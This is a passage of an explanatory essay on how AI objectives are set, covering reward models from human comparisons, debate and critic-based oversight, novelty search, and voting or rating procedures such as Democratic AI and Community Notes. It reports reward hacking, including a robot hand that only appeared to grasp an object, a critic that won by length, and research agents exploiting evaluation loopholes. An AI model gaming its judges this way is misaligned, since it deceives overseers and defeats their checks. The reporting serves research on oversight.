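Here skill means the judge's chance of picking the better result, minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge picks the better one 70 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a small training step improves the learner in proportion to this gain. Training stalls if the learner's results all become alike or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. It does harm if the judge starts to favour the worse results, which can happen when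 the learner learns to fool the judge.

A judge therefore needs to be reasonably consistent. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so even when one clip has a far higher reward, the predicted chance that a person chooses it is only 95 per cent. Random errors mostly slow learning. On the Atari games, training with human comparisons often worked as well as training with about 60 per cent as many comparisons from an artificial judge that applied the true score without error.

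Circular preferences are a bigger problem than mistaken choices. If someone firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores for the three results can match those choices. The method also doesn't use judgments that two results cannot be compared. In the 2017 experiments, the program discarded those pairs.

Consistency is of little help if the judge cannot see what matters. OpenAI's team trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image to help people judge depth, which they could do because they already knew what their judges were missing. Councillors judging Bloomington's bus networks by their maps would have the same difficulty. Someone who admires a picture also cannot tell whether the program copied it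 from one they have never seen.

People must also judge the kind of results that the learner now produces. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, when the learner was still playing badly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model then penalised losing points but did not reward winning them. Some learners trained on it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. That is practical when people are comparing two-second clips, but much less so when they are comparing town plans that each take a year to assess.

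### Critics and debaters

People already get help with things they cannot judge alone, for instance from a surveyor when they buy a house. Leike and colleagues propose training AI systems to give similar help. People would first train assistants on tasks they can judge unaided, then use those assistants to help judge a harder task. A council considering a thirty-year transport plan might have one assistant look for errors in the cost estimates and another summarise the likely effect on rents. Systems trained with that help could then assist with even harder tasks. The weak point is that an error in an early assistant can pass into everything trained with its help.

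In another version, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend. The judge need not check a whole chain of reasoning, because each debater has an incentive to point out where the other went wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) sets out the mathematical case. If the number of rounds can grow as a polynomial in the size of the problem, a judge with similarly limited time can certify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with similarly limited memory, however long the computer took. Many such problems appear to be far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The paper argues that research should nevertheless concentrate on learning, because a supervisor has to train a system to find the right answers as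 well as check the answers it gives.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without expert knowledge. Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. After reading it, they chose again. Of 92 people, 38 (41.3 per cent) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way.

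Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser with no opponent, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The result for debate is encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50 per cent. The debate group started below that level partly because the researchers had balanced it so that about half its members held a false belief about the general subject. It also started ten points below the adviser group, which makes the two harder to compare. Accuracy was higher when the researchers combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, weighting each by confidence. These combined verdicts were right 65.3 per cent of the time, up from 45.8 per cent before the debate. Among AI judges, debate improved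 GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance.

A verdict that is right 58 or 65 per cent of the time can still be useful as a reward, because training averages over many verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a form of debate as a way to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version the judge was given only the solution, and in the other it was also given a critique from a second player, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

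Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 with it and 77.3 for a model trained on the true answers, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer, so accuracy held up instead of falling as training went on. This matters because, without true answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

In early trials, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which swayed the judge, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. They note that such a limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

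Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite tests of oversight in four games, including debate, where every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

All these debate experiments used questions with known answers, which let the researchers count the judges' mistakes. Kenton and colleagues warn that without such answers an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. A debate about bus plans X and Y could correct a resident who had misread the journey times, but where people disagree about the goal itself, there would be no mistake to correct. Leike and colleagues design their method for one learner with one user and leave aside whose preferences should count.

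## The view that search works better without an objective

The methods described so far all give the learner a score to increase, whether it comes from the rules of Go or from a person comparing two clips. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think this is often the wrong way to search for remarkable results. They argue that the steps towards such a result seldom resemble it, so a learner rewarded for resemblance will miss them. If Lehman and Stanley are right, even a perfect definition of the goal might not help much, because it would still be a poor guide to the steps that lead there.

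### Steps that don't look like progress

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like getting more stuck. A learner rewarded for pulling outwards would never try pushing inwards. Researchers call a reward deceptive when following it leads to a dead end.

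The same two researchers argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that rewards become less informative as goals become more ambitious. They point out that natural evolution has no final goal, and that technology, mathematics and art have no single fixed goal. These examples give the argument some support, but they leave out the unguided searches that produced nothing. AlphaGo also found its unexpected move 37 while pursuing a fixed objective.

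A more direct example is Picbreeder, a website Stanley and his students built in 2007. Visitors clicked on a picture they liked to get random variations on it, and could publish the results for others to continue from. Stanley once chose what looked like an alien face, and several generations later it had become a racing car, according to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a profile of the team he now leads there. Someone trying to make a car would have had no reason to pick the face.

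Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), tried to re-evolve pictures that Picbreeder's users had found, this time with a reward for resembling the target. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that this fails, even though people had already reached the same pictures. But they add that gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's settings a little at each step to reduce the error, works well on a network with a predefined structure. So a target that fails as a guide for one kind of search may work for another.

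### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards a result for differing from earlier ones. They combined it with an evolutionary algorithm, a form of trial and error that tests a population of candidates, copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. With novelty as the score, the program does the following:

1. It describes each candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, this can be the position where the robot ends up.
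2. It finds the *k* most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier results.
3. It averages the distances to them: novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ distance(*x*, neighbour *i*).
4. It adds the candidate to the archive if this number is above a threshold.
5. It breeds the next candidates from those with the highest novelty.

Suppose the town's planners describe each bus plan by its average and longest journey times, and the archive holds plan X (20 and 60 minutes) and plan Y (25 and 35 minutes). With *k* = 2 and straight-line distance, a small variation on X (22 and 58 minutes) is 2.8 away from X and 23.2 from Y, so its novelty is 13. A plan that sends every bus on a longer route (45 and 50 minutes) scores 26. The search ranks this plan higher than the variation on X, although it is worse than Y on both measures.

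Lehman and Stanley expect such a search to make progress because easy novelties run out. A simulated two-legged robot at first earns its reward by falling over in different ways. Once it has tried those, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

### The maze experiment

They tested this on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network, that had to find their way through mazes. One version of the program rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, another rewarded them for ending far from where other robots had ended, and a third gave rewards at random. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot could score well for closeness and have no way forward.

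| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, the distance reward worked every time but needed about three times as many trials as novelty search, on average 56,334 against 18,274. In the hard maze, it did no better than chance. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), by other researchers, found the same pattern in its hardest maze, where novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and search by objective in none.

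Novelty search had a smaller advantage with the two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, the robots it produced walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots rewarded for distance walked. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the other method's best.

These experiments show that a reward can measure success accurately and still be a bad guide for search. But the researchers had a definite goal throughout. The program ignored it when choosing which robots to breed from, but checked every robot against it to determine when to stop. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than search by objective, and suggest using an objective afterwards to refine what novelty search finds.

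### Deciding what counts as different

Novelty search almost stopped working when the researchers removed two of the maze's outer walls, because the robot could then keep finding new places in the empty space outside. In the closed maze, the walls had partly served the purpose of an objective by leaving the robot few new places to go except further in.

Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. Lehman and Stanley write that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", and in the maze they recorded where the robot ended. The goal was also a location. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, success in the hard maze fell to 11 runs in 40, because robots in very different places could look alike. But the description didn't have to be precise. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still usually succeeded.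 A much longer description that tracked the robot's whole route did no significant harm.

Critics can fairly say that such a description already contains a judgement about what matters. If the planners describe bus plans only by journey times, two plans with the same journey times but very different fares count as the same plan, and the search may discard one. But this judgement is arguably smaller than the one an objective requires. Residents of the centre and the edge of town could agree that average and longest journeys both matter without agreeing how much weight each deserves, and novelty search needs only the first agreement. This helps when goals are contested, though it doesn't help people whose concern was left out of the description.

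### Asking a language model what is interesting

Difference alone is also a poor measure of how interesting a behavior is. Lehman and Stanley admit that a robot that keeps finding new places to stop in a maze is soon "underwhelming" to watch. One remedy is to use a language model to judge which behaviors are interesting, on the theory that it has learned from people's writing what they find interesting.

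Zhang and colleagues (2023), including Lehman and Stanley, tried this in *OMNI*. They used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 dull ones, such as collecting the same material several times, and 1,023 impossible ones. One learner practised tasks at random and learned 3 of the interesting ones. Another concentrated on tasks where its success rate was changing and learned 9. A third did the same, but also used GPT-3 to pick out tasks people would find interesting, and learned 14.

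In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks, and the learner mastered 13, against 2 and 0 for the other methods. Those methods drew their tasks at random, and most were too hard, so the result depends as much on how difficult the tasks were as on how interesting they were. In Crafter, the researchers had decided beforehand which 15 tasks were interesting. The model's success shows that it can recognise pointless repetition, which few people would call interesting.

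People disagree more about what is interesting in other areas. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate mathematics problems. The models' average ratings explained between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings, a good result given that one half of the human group predicted the other half at 72 per cent. But most models missed how widely people's ratings were spread. On one measure of this, two halves of the human group differed by 9.5, while GPT-5 differed from people by 21.2. The reasoning models' ratings of interest also matched their ratings of difficulty almost exactly, whereas people's ratings of the two were only loosely related. A learner guided by such a model would follow something like an average taste and miss the disagreement that makes a goal contested.

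Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to go wrong once a learner optimises hard against it, and they propose correcting it with regular human feedback. The model would then be a reward model for interest, and like other reward models it would depend on people recognising a good result when they see one.

Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models. In each session, a model chose among 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and then published one. After 2,000 sessions, the researchers compared the collection with the human one. The models tended to return to the same few pictures and publish dozens of near-copies. Giving them 1,000 different personalities raised one measure of variety to 0.734, slightly above the human 0.730, but 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures were now unreadable visual noise, which the measure counted as variety.

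### Open-ended systems and newer results

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness in a way that excludes noise. They call a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if, however many the observer has seen, harder ones to predict will come later. They are learnable if seeing more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. Random static on a television is not open-ended because, once the observer knows it is random, there is nothing more to discover.

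"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it has to keep producing knowledge that people don't have. This gives only limited support for abandoning objectives, because its first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which was rewarded only for winning. The paper's definition of open-endedness also depends on the observer. What counts as interesting is whatever the observer chooses to learn about, and the paper states that observers differ.

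Novelty has had mixed results in recent tests of language-model agents. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that models that produced more novel solutions did not perform better, while frequent small improvements strongly predicted success. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), agents working on machine-learning problems tried unusual approaches but did not get higher scores from them. One agent got the same accuracy six times in a row while refining a method that had reached its limit. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by research agents and judged three to be truly novel. Agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to have found a loophole in the evaluation than a new idea that worked.

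Proponents can reply that none of this contradicts the maze result. When small improvements lead steadily towards the objective, it isn't deceptive and there is little reason to ignore it. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman distinguish improving a golf swing from achieving a dream, and say that objectives offer less assurance for the second. But nobody can be sure in advance which kind of problem they have.

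### Novelty in public life

A simulated robot can fail 30,000 times without harming anyone. But people organise their lives around buses and schools, so the disruption of a change can itself hurt them. In Boston, one complaint about the new school hours was that families would have to pay for more after-school care. A search that tried out unusual timetables on real families would repeatedly impose such burdens, mostly for plans it then discarded.

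Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that such systems are unpredictable by design. A safety check on today's results gives little evidence about later ones, which are supposed to be different. There is also no fixed objective to inspect, so the designers' values are built into the process for choosing which results to keep, where mistakes are harder to find.

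The obvious precaution is to search in simulation and keep only candidates that meet some minimum standard, which Lehman and Stanley suggest for other reasons. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applies such a standard. It keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves, and admits only those that run and can still edit code. A town could similarly reject any plan with a journey over an hour. People may find it easier to agree on what is unacceptable than on what is best, but the result still depends on the limit they choose, since Plan X passes at 60 minutes and fails at 45. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to steer an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

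### Choosing from the archive

Even a safe search produces an archive that someone has to pick from. At Lila Sciences, which is building automated laboratories, people still set priorities and check that the results make sense. The company's researchers rely heavily on quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best result of each kind. One researcher explains the idea with restaurants. The algorithm lists the highest-rated restaurant at each price in each San Francisco neighbourhood, rather than the single highest-rated one in the city. The ratings bring back an objective, but the algorithm uses them only to compare restaurants with the same price and neighbourhood.

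*QD-Rec* (2026) applies this approach to recommendations by searching for pairs of an option and a reason to choose it. Human raters scored its suggestions higher for quality than those of other methods designed to produce variety. This makes it useful for drawing up a shortlist, and the person who receives the list still makes the decision.

A town could do the same with its buses, keeping the plan with the shortest average journey for each limit on the longest journey. The search would keep both X and Y, and might add a plan nobody had thought of, with an average journey of 22 minutes and a longest journey of 45. It might also find a plan that beats both X and Y on both measures, which would resolve most of the quarrel. Otherwise the council would have better compromises to consider, but no new reason to prefer one of them.

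This problem didn't arise in Picbreeder, because a visitor who liked faces and another who liked cars could both add to the same archive without giving anything up. The town can archive as many bus plans as it likes, but it can run only one, and everyone has to use it.

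## The view that a fair procedure can replace agreement

The town's residents don't have to agree on the best bus plan before the buses start. People who lose a vote often accept the result because they accept voting as a way to decide, even if they still prefer the other plan. Some researchers want to apply this idea to machine learning. If people who disagree about what is good can accept a way of deciding, a learner can use the result as its reward.

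A fair procedure adds to the reward models described earlier because it also determines whose judgements count and how much. People can still disagree about which procedure to use, and impossibility theorems about voting show that no voting rule has every property people might want. The approach works only where people find it easier to agree on a procedure than on an outcome.

### Democratic AI

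*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the fullest test. The team, mostly at DeepMind, trained a program to share out money in whatever way the people concerned would vote for, so as to avoid building researchers' own idea of fairness into the reward.

The experiment was an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In every round, one player, called the head, gets 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players, who earn real money.

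The researchers took three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's share on the fraction of their coins they put in, on the principle that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting position. Suppose the head player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and three tail players with 4 coins each put in everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

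| Rule | Head's payout | Each tail player's payout | Head's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the egalitarian rule, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so players earn more by keeping everything. When people played under this rule, contributions fell from round to round. The libertarian rule removes that incentive but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player in this example ends up with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. Tail players soon learned to contribute under this rule, but head players did not, which left less to share.

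### Training a rule to win votes

Training took 10,000 steps with about 2,000 votes in each, far too many to collect from people. The researchers therefore built simulated players, neural networks that learned from thousands of earlier human games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they started with. If *R*(A) is a player's total payout under rule A, divided by the number of coins the player gets each round, then

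probability that the player votes for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

Reward models use the same curve for comparisons. Ten extra coins over a game raise *R* by 1 for the head, which raises an even chance of getting the head's vote to 80 per cent. The same ten coins raise *R* by 5 for a tail player who gets 2 coins a round, which makes that player's vote almost certain.

The learner was a network that took each player's coins and contributions in the current round as input and divided the fund among the four players. Its reward was its expected number of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among simulated players. The researchers then tried the learned rule on new people, added their games to the data and trained the network again.

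In the final tests, people played one game under the learned rule and one under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a last paid game. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
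| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. The learned rule did worst against the liberal egalitarian rule. In groups where the tail players had only 2 or 4 coins, the learned rule got 47.4 per cent of the votes, close enough to half that the difference could be due to chance.

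The learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins they put in, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. It thus helped people who started with less and penalized free riders. Nobody had written either feature into the reward, and Koster and colleagues note that the combination doesn't belong to any one philosophy of justice.

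When coins were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players gave nearly everything to the three tail players, who had three of the four votes. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the tail players. A learner that aims for votes therefore needs an accurate model of how people will respond, as well as a count of who is in the majority.

It is less clear what the votes measured. After voting, players answered questions about the two rules, including which was fairer and which would be better for everyone. Koster and colleagues report in the preprint's supplement that by far the best predictor of a vote was the player's belief about which rule would be better for them personally. The votes therefore mostly combined people's interests, and only partly their views about what is fair. A supporter of procedures can accept this, because voters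 in an election don't have to give reasons. But it means the learner found a popular division of the money, which is different from finding one that people had judged good.

### When designers choose the measure

A learner can also design economic rules without a vote. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020), one learner plays a government that sets tax rates, and others play citizens who work, trade and pay the taxes. The citizens learn to do as well as they can after tax. The designers chose the government's reward, a measure of social welfare that multiplies equality by productivity.

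Compared with a free market, the learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. The designers' measure multiplies equality by productivity, so it rose by about 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Someone who cares only about total output would count the same result as an 11 per cent loss.

In a later paper, *The AI Economist* (2021), the team also tried a measure that adds up everyone's welfare and gives more weight to people with low incomes. The learned taxes came first on both this weighted sum and equality times productivity. Taxes based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez always beat US federal taxes on the weighted sum, but often lost to them on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in one simulated world the learned taxes beat the Saez formula by 8 per cent on the weighted sum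 and 12 per cent on the product. It adds that these rankings depend on the measure, and on citizens responding to tax only in ways the simulation allows.

The DeepMind group later moved in this direction too. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a shared pool of resources that players can use up, like a fishery. In each round, a planner divides resources from the pool among four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, up to the pool's limit. This time the learner's reward was the total amount the players kept over the whole game. The researchers present this as an improvement on votes because it measures the group's long-term welfare.

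Two simple rules did badly with human players. When the planner gave everyone an equal share, people returned too little and the pool usually ran dry. When it gave more to those who had returned more, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and could never rejoin. No game under that rule ended with all four players still taking part. The learned planner cut people off often but briefly, and was more generous when the pool was full. Its players kept about 150 per cent more than players under the best of the simple rules, and their shares were more equal.

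The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the learned one and was understandable to people. It performed about as well and was more popular. The reward had no term for how understandable a rule was, so training did not favor understandable rules, whereas a vote can register people's preference for them even if no one thought of it beforehand.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions, taxes and redistribution. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the shared-pool problem to networks where each person is also a local pool for their neighbours. The planner again influences cooperation only by allocating resources.

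### The Habermas Machine

A majority vote counts a rule that 55 per cent of people like as a success, however much the other 45 per cent dislike it. Other systems look for results that people on both sides can support. The Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it mediates between the members of a small group, usually five people:

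1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election with one equal vote per person picks a winner. Repeating this gives a small set of statements.
4. The people themselves rank these statements, which decides the real winner.
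5. Each person writes a criticism of the winner. The model drafts revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
6. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The election rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Otherwise two similar statements that most people liked could both lose to a third that fewer people liked.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups also had a human mediator, a participant who wasn't a professional but had received some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. In this test, neither the mediators nor the machine revised their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more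 after the researchers allowed for length.

The researchers scored agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20. Across the three main samples, the score rose by about 8 points after mediation. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group raises its score by 40, so the average change is equivalent to one person doing so in one of every five such groups. In the first sample, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In groups that only read and rated one another's opinions, the score did not change. The team measured all this immediately afterwards, so these results don't show whether discussion produces lasting agreement.

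The statements reflected the minority's opinions at least in proportion to its size. The minority made up 29 per cent of the average divided group, and in an analysis of the wording, its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than the minority's. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, views converged on some issues, such as reducing the number of people in prison, but not on Brexit.

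*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. Tessler and colleagues concede that their method may lose some of this, because people who write privately to a machine don't see each other's expressions or get to know one another.

### Community Notes

Community Notes applies the same idea on a much larger scale. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough.

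An early version of the system required 84 per cent of the ratings to be positive. A large or well-organised group could therefore get its own notes through. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter replaced this with a model that predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = base rate + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

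A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The base rate is how often people rate notes as helpful, and leniency accounts for some raters being more generous than others. The last term is positive if the rater and note lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The program estimates all the terms from the ratings rather than from questions about politics, but the viewpoints it finds correspond closely to left and right.

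A note's score is only its helpfulness term, the part of its appeal that raters' viewpoints don't explain. Suppose the base rate is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and nine in ten have a viewpoint of +1 while the rest have −1.

| Note | Helpful, raters at +1 | Helpful, raters at −1 | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.45 | 0 |
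| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

Note A passes the old 84 per cent test and note B fails it. Under the new model, B scores 0.2, while A scores 0 because its popularity comes entirely from sharing the majority's viewpoint. The actual program also pulls every note's score towards zero, so a note needs a good number of ratings to score far from zero.

In surveys, Wojcik and colleagues found that people of different political affiliations rated notes chosen this way more helpful than those chosen by the 84 per cent rule. On Twitter, people who saw a note were less likely to share the post.

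### Training on the ratings

The score was designed to select notes, but it could also serve as a reward for training language models. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, with people still deciding which notes appear. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft note. A program would calculate the note's expected score from those predictions, and the language model would be trained to raise that score. Unlike the reward model in the backflip experiment, this one would preserve the raters' disagreements until the score is calculated.

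In the first field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) gave a language model detailed instructions and search tools instead of such training. Over three months, the model posted 1,614 notes on X, and Li and Bakker compared its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

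X showed the public 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the difference largely to timing, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When they counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

X's own team has since built the Community Writer, which drafts notes using a version of the language model Grok trained on what raters had previously found helpful (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Other models predict which posts will attract a successful note, reject weak drafts, and delete notes whose early ratings look bad. In June 2026 the system wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed to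 the public. These figures cannot show how much the training on ratings contributed, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model and the paper makes only limited comparisons between writing techniques.

X is also testing notes that people and a model write together. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how a model drafts a note when an experienced contributor requests one, and volunteers rate it and suggest changes. This resembles the Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and criticism, but it uses the Community Notes score instead of the election.

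Only some of these projects trained a system on a procedure's verdict. The others used the verdict only to select among finished results or compare them.

| System | What it learned from | Role of people's collective verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic AI | Simulated votes, as a reward | Real votes tested the finished rule |
| The AI Economist | A welfare formula, as a reward | None |
| Shared-pool planner | Total amount kept, as a reward | Players' preferences compared finished rules |
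| Habermas Machine | Example statements and a model of each person's preferences | Elections selected among drafts |
| Li and Bakker's writer | No special training | Ratings selected which notes to show |
| Community Writer | Past ratings of notes | Ratings selected which notes to show |

The evidence for using a verdict as a reward is therefore weaker than the evidence for using it to select among drafts. Democratic AI is the clearest example of reinforcement learning on votes, and those votes came from simulated players in a small game. Training on a verdict is also riskier than selection, because a learner can discover a weakness in the voters over thousands of steps and specialise in exploiting it. An election among a few drafts can favour a statement that exploits such a weakness only if one of the drafts happens to do so.

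### Who chooses the voters and the options

Any procedure needs a list of voters and a list of options, and whoever draws up those lists can affect the result. Democratic AI's learned rule won 66 per cent of the votes against one rival and under 55 per cent against another. The researchers chose the rivals and the distribution of coins. They regard this as a safeguard because it leaves people in control of what the system competes against, and they say they are not advocating government by AI. But it also means the designers still influenced the result of the vote.

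Community Notes also restricts whose ratings count. According to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), the program excludes people who have rated fewer than ten notes. It then first estimates all the scores, uses those estimates to judge how helpful each rater has been, and recalculates the scores without the ratings of those who do poorly. This protects the system from careless and malicious raters, but it could also silence a group that sincerely sees things differently.

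The options that raters are given have become a bigger concern. DiResta and two colleagues report in *Briefing* (2026) that six accounts run by X wrote 55 per cent of the notes rated helpful in September 2026. Twitter started the programme partly to stop deciding for itself what counts as misinformation, and DiResta argues that X has now taken back much of that power. Raters can still reject notes that X's system writes, but they can choose only among notes that have been proposed.

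Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as any other AI writer, under the same limits, and that human raters still decide what appears. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had only AI-written proposals, and Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative. DiResta points out that outsiders have to pay for access to Grok and to X's data, while X's engineers get both free. When X's writers and another AI writer cover the same post, X's writers are also first with a note 90 per cent of the time.

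Open nominations, which Community Notes uses, are a partial answer. The town could let any resident propose a bus plan and have a learning system search for more. The town would still have to decide whether commuters from other towns may vote, and nobody can collect votes from the people who will live there in thirty years.

### Majorities and minorities

A learner that maximises votes isn't rewarded for helping people whose votes it doesn't need. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits this "tyranny of the majority" from democracy. In their game the problem was mild, because the poorer players were in the majority and the richest could retaliate by keeping their coins. Residents on the edge of town can't retaliate, because the buses in the centre will run just as well without them. If 70 per cent of the voters live in the centre, plan X will win even if people on the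 edge lose their jobs because of the 60-minute journey.

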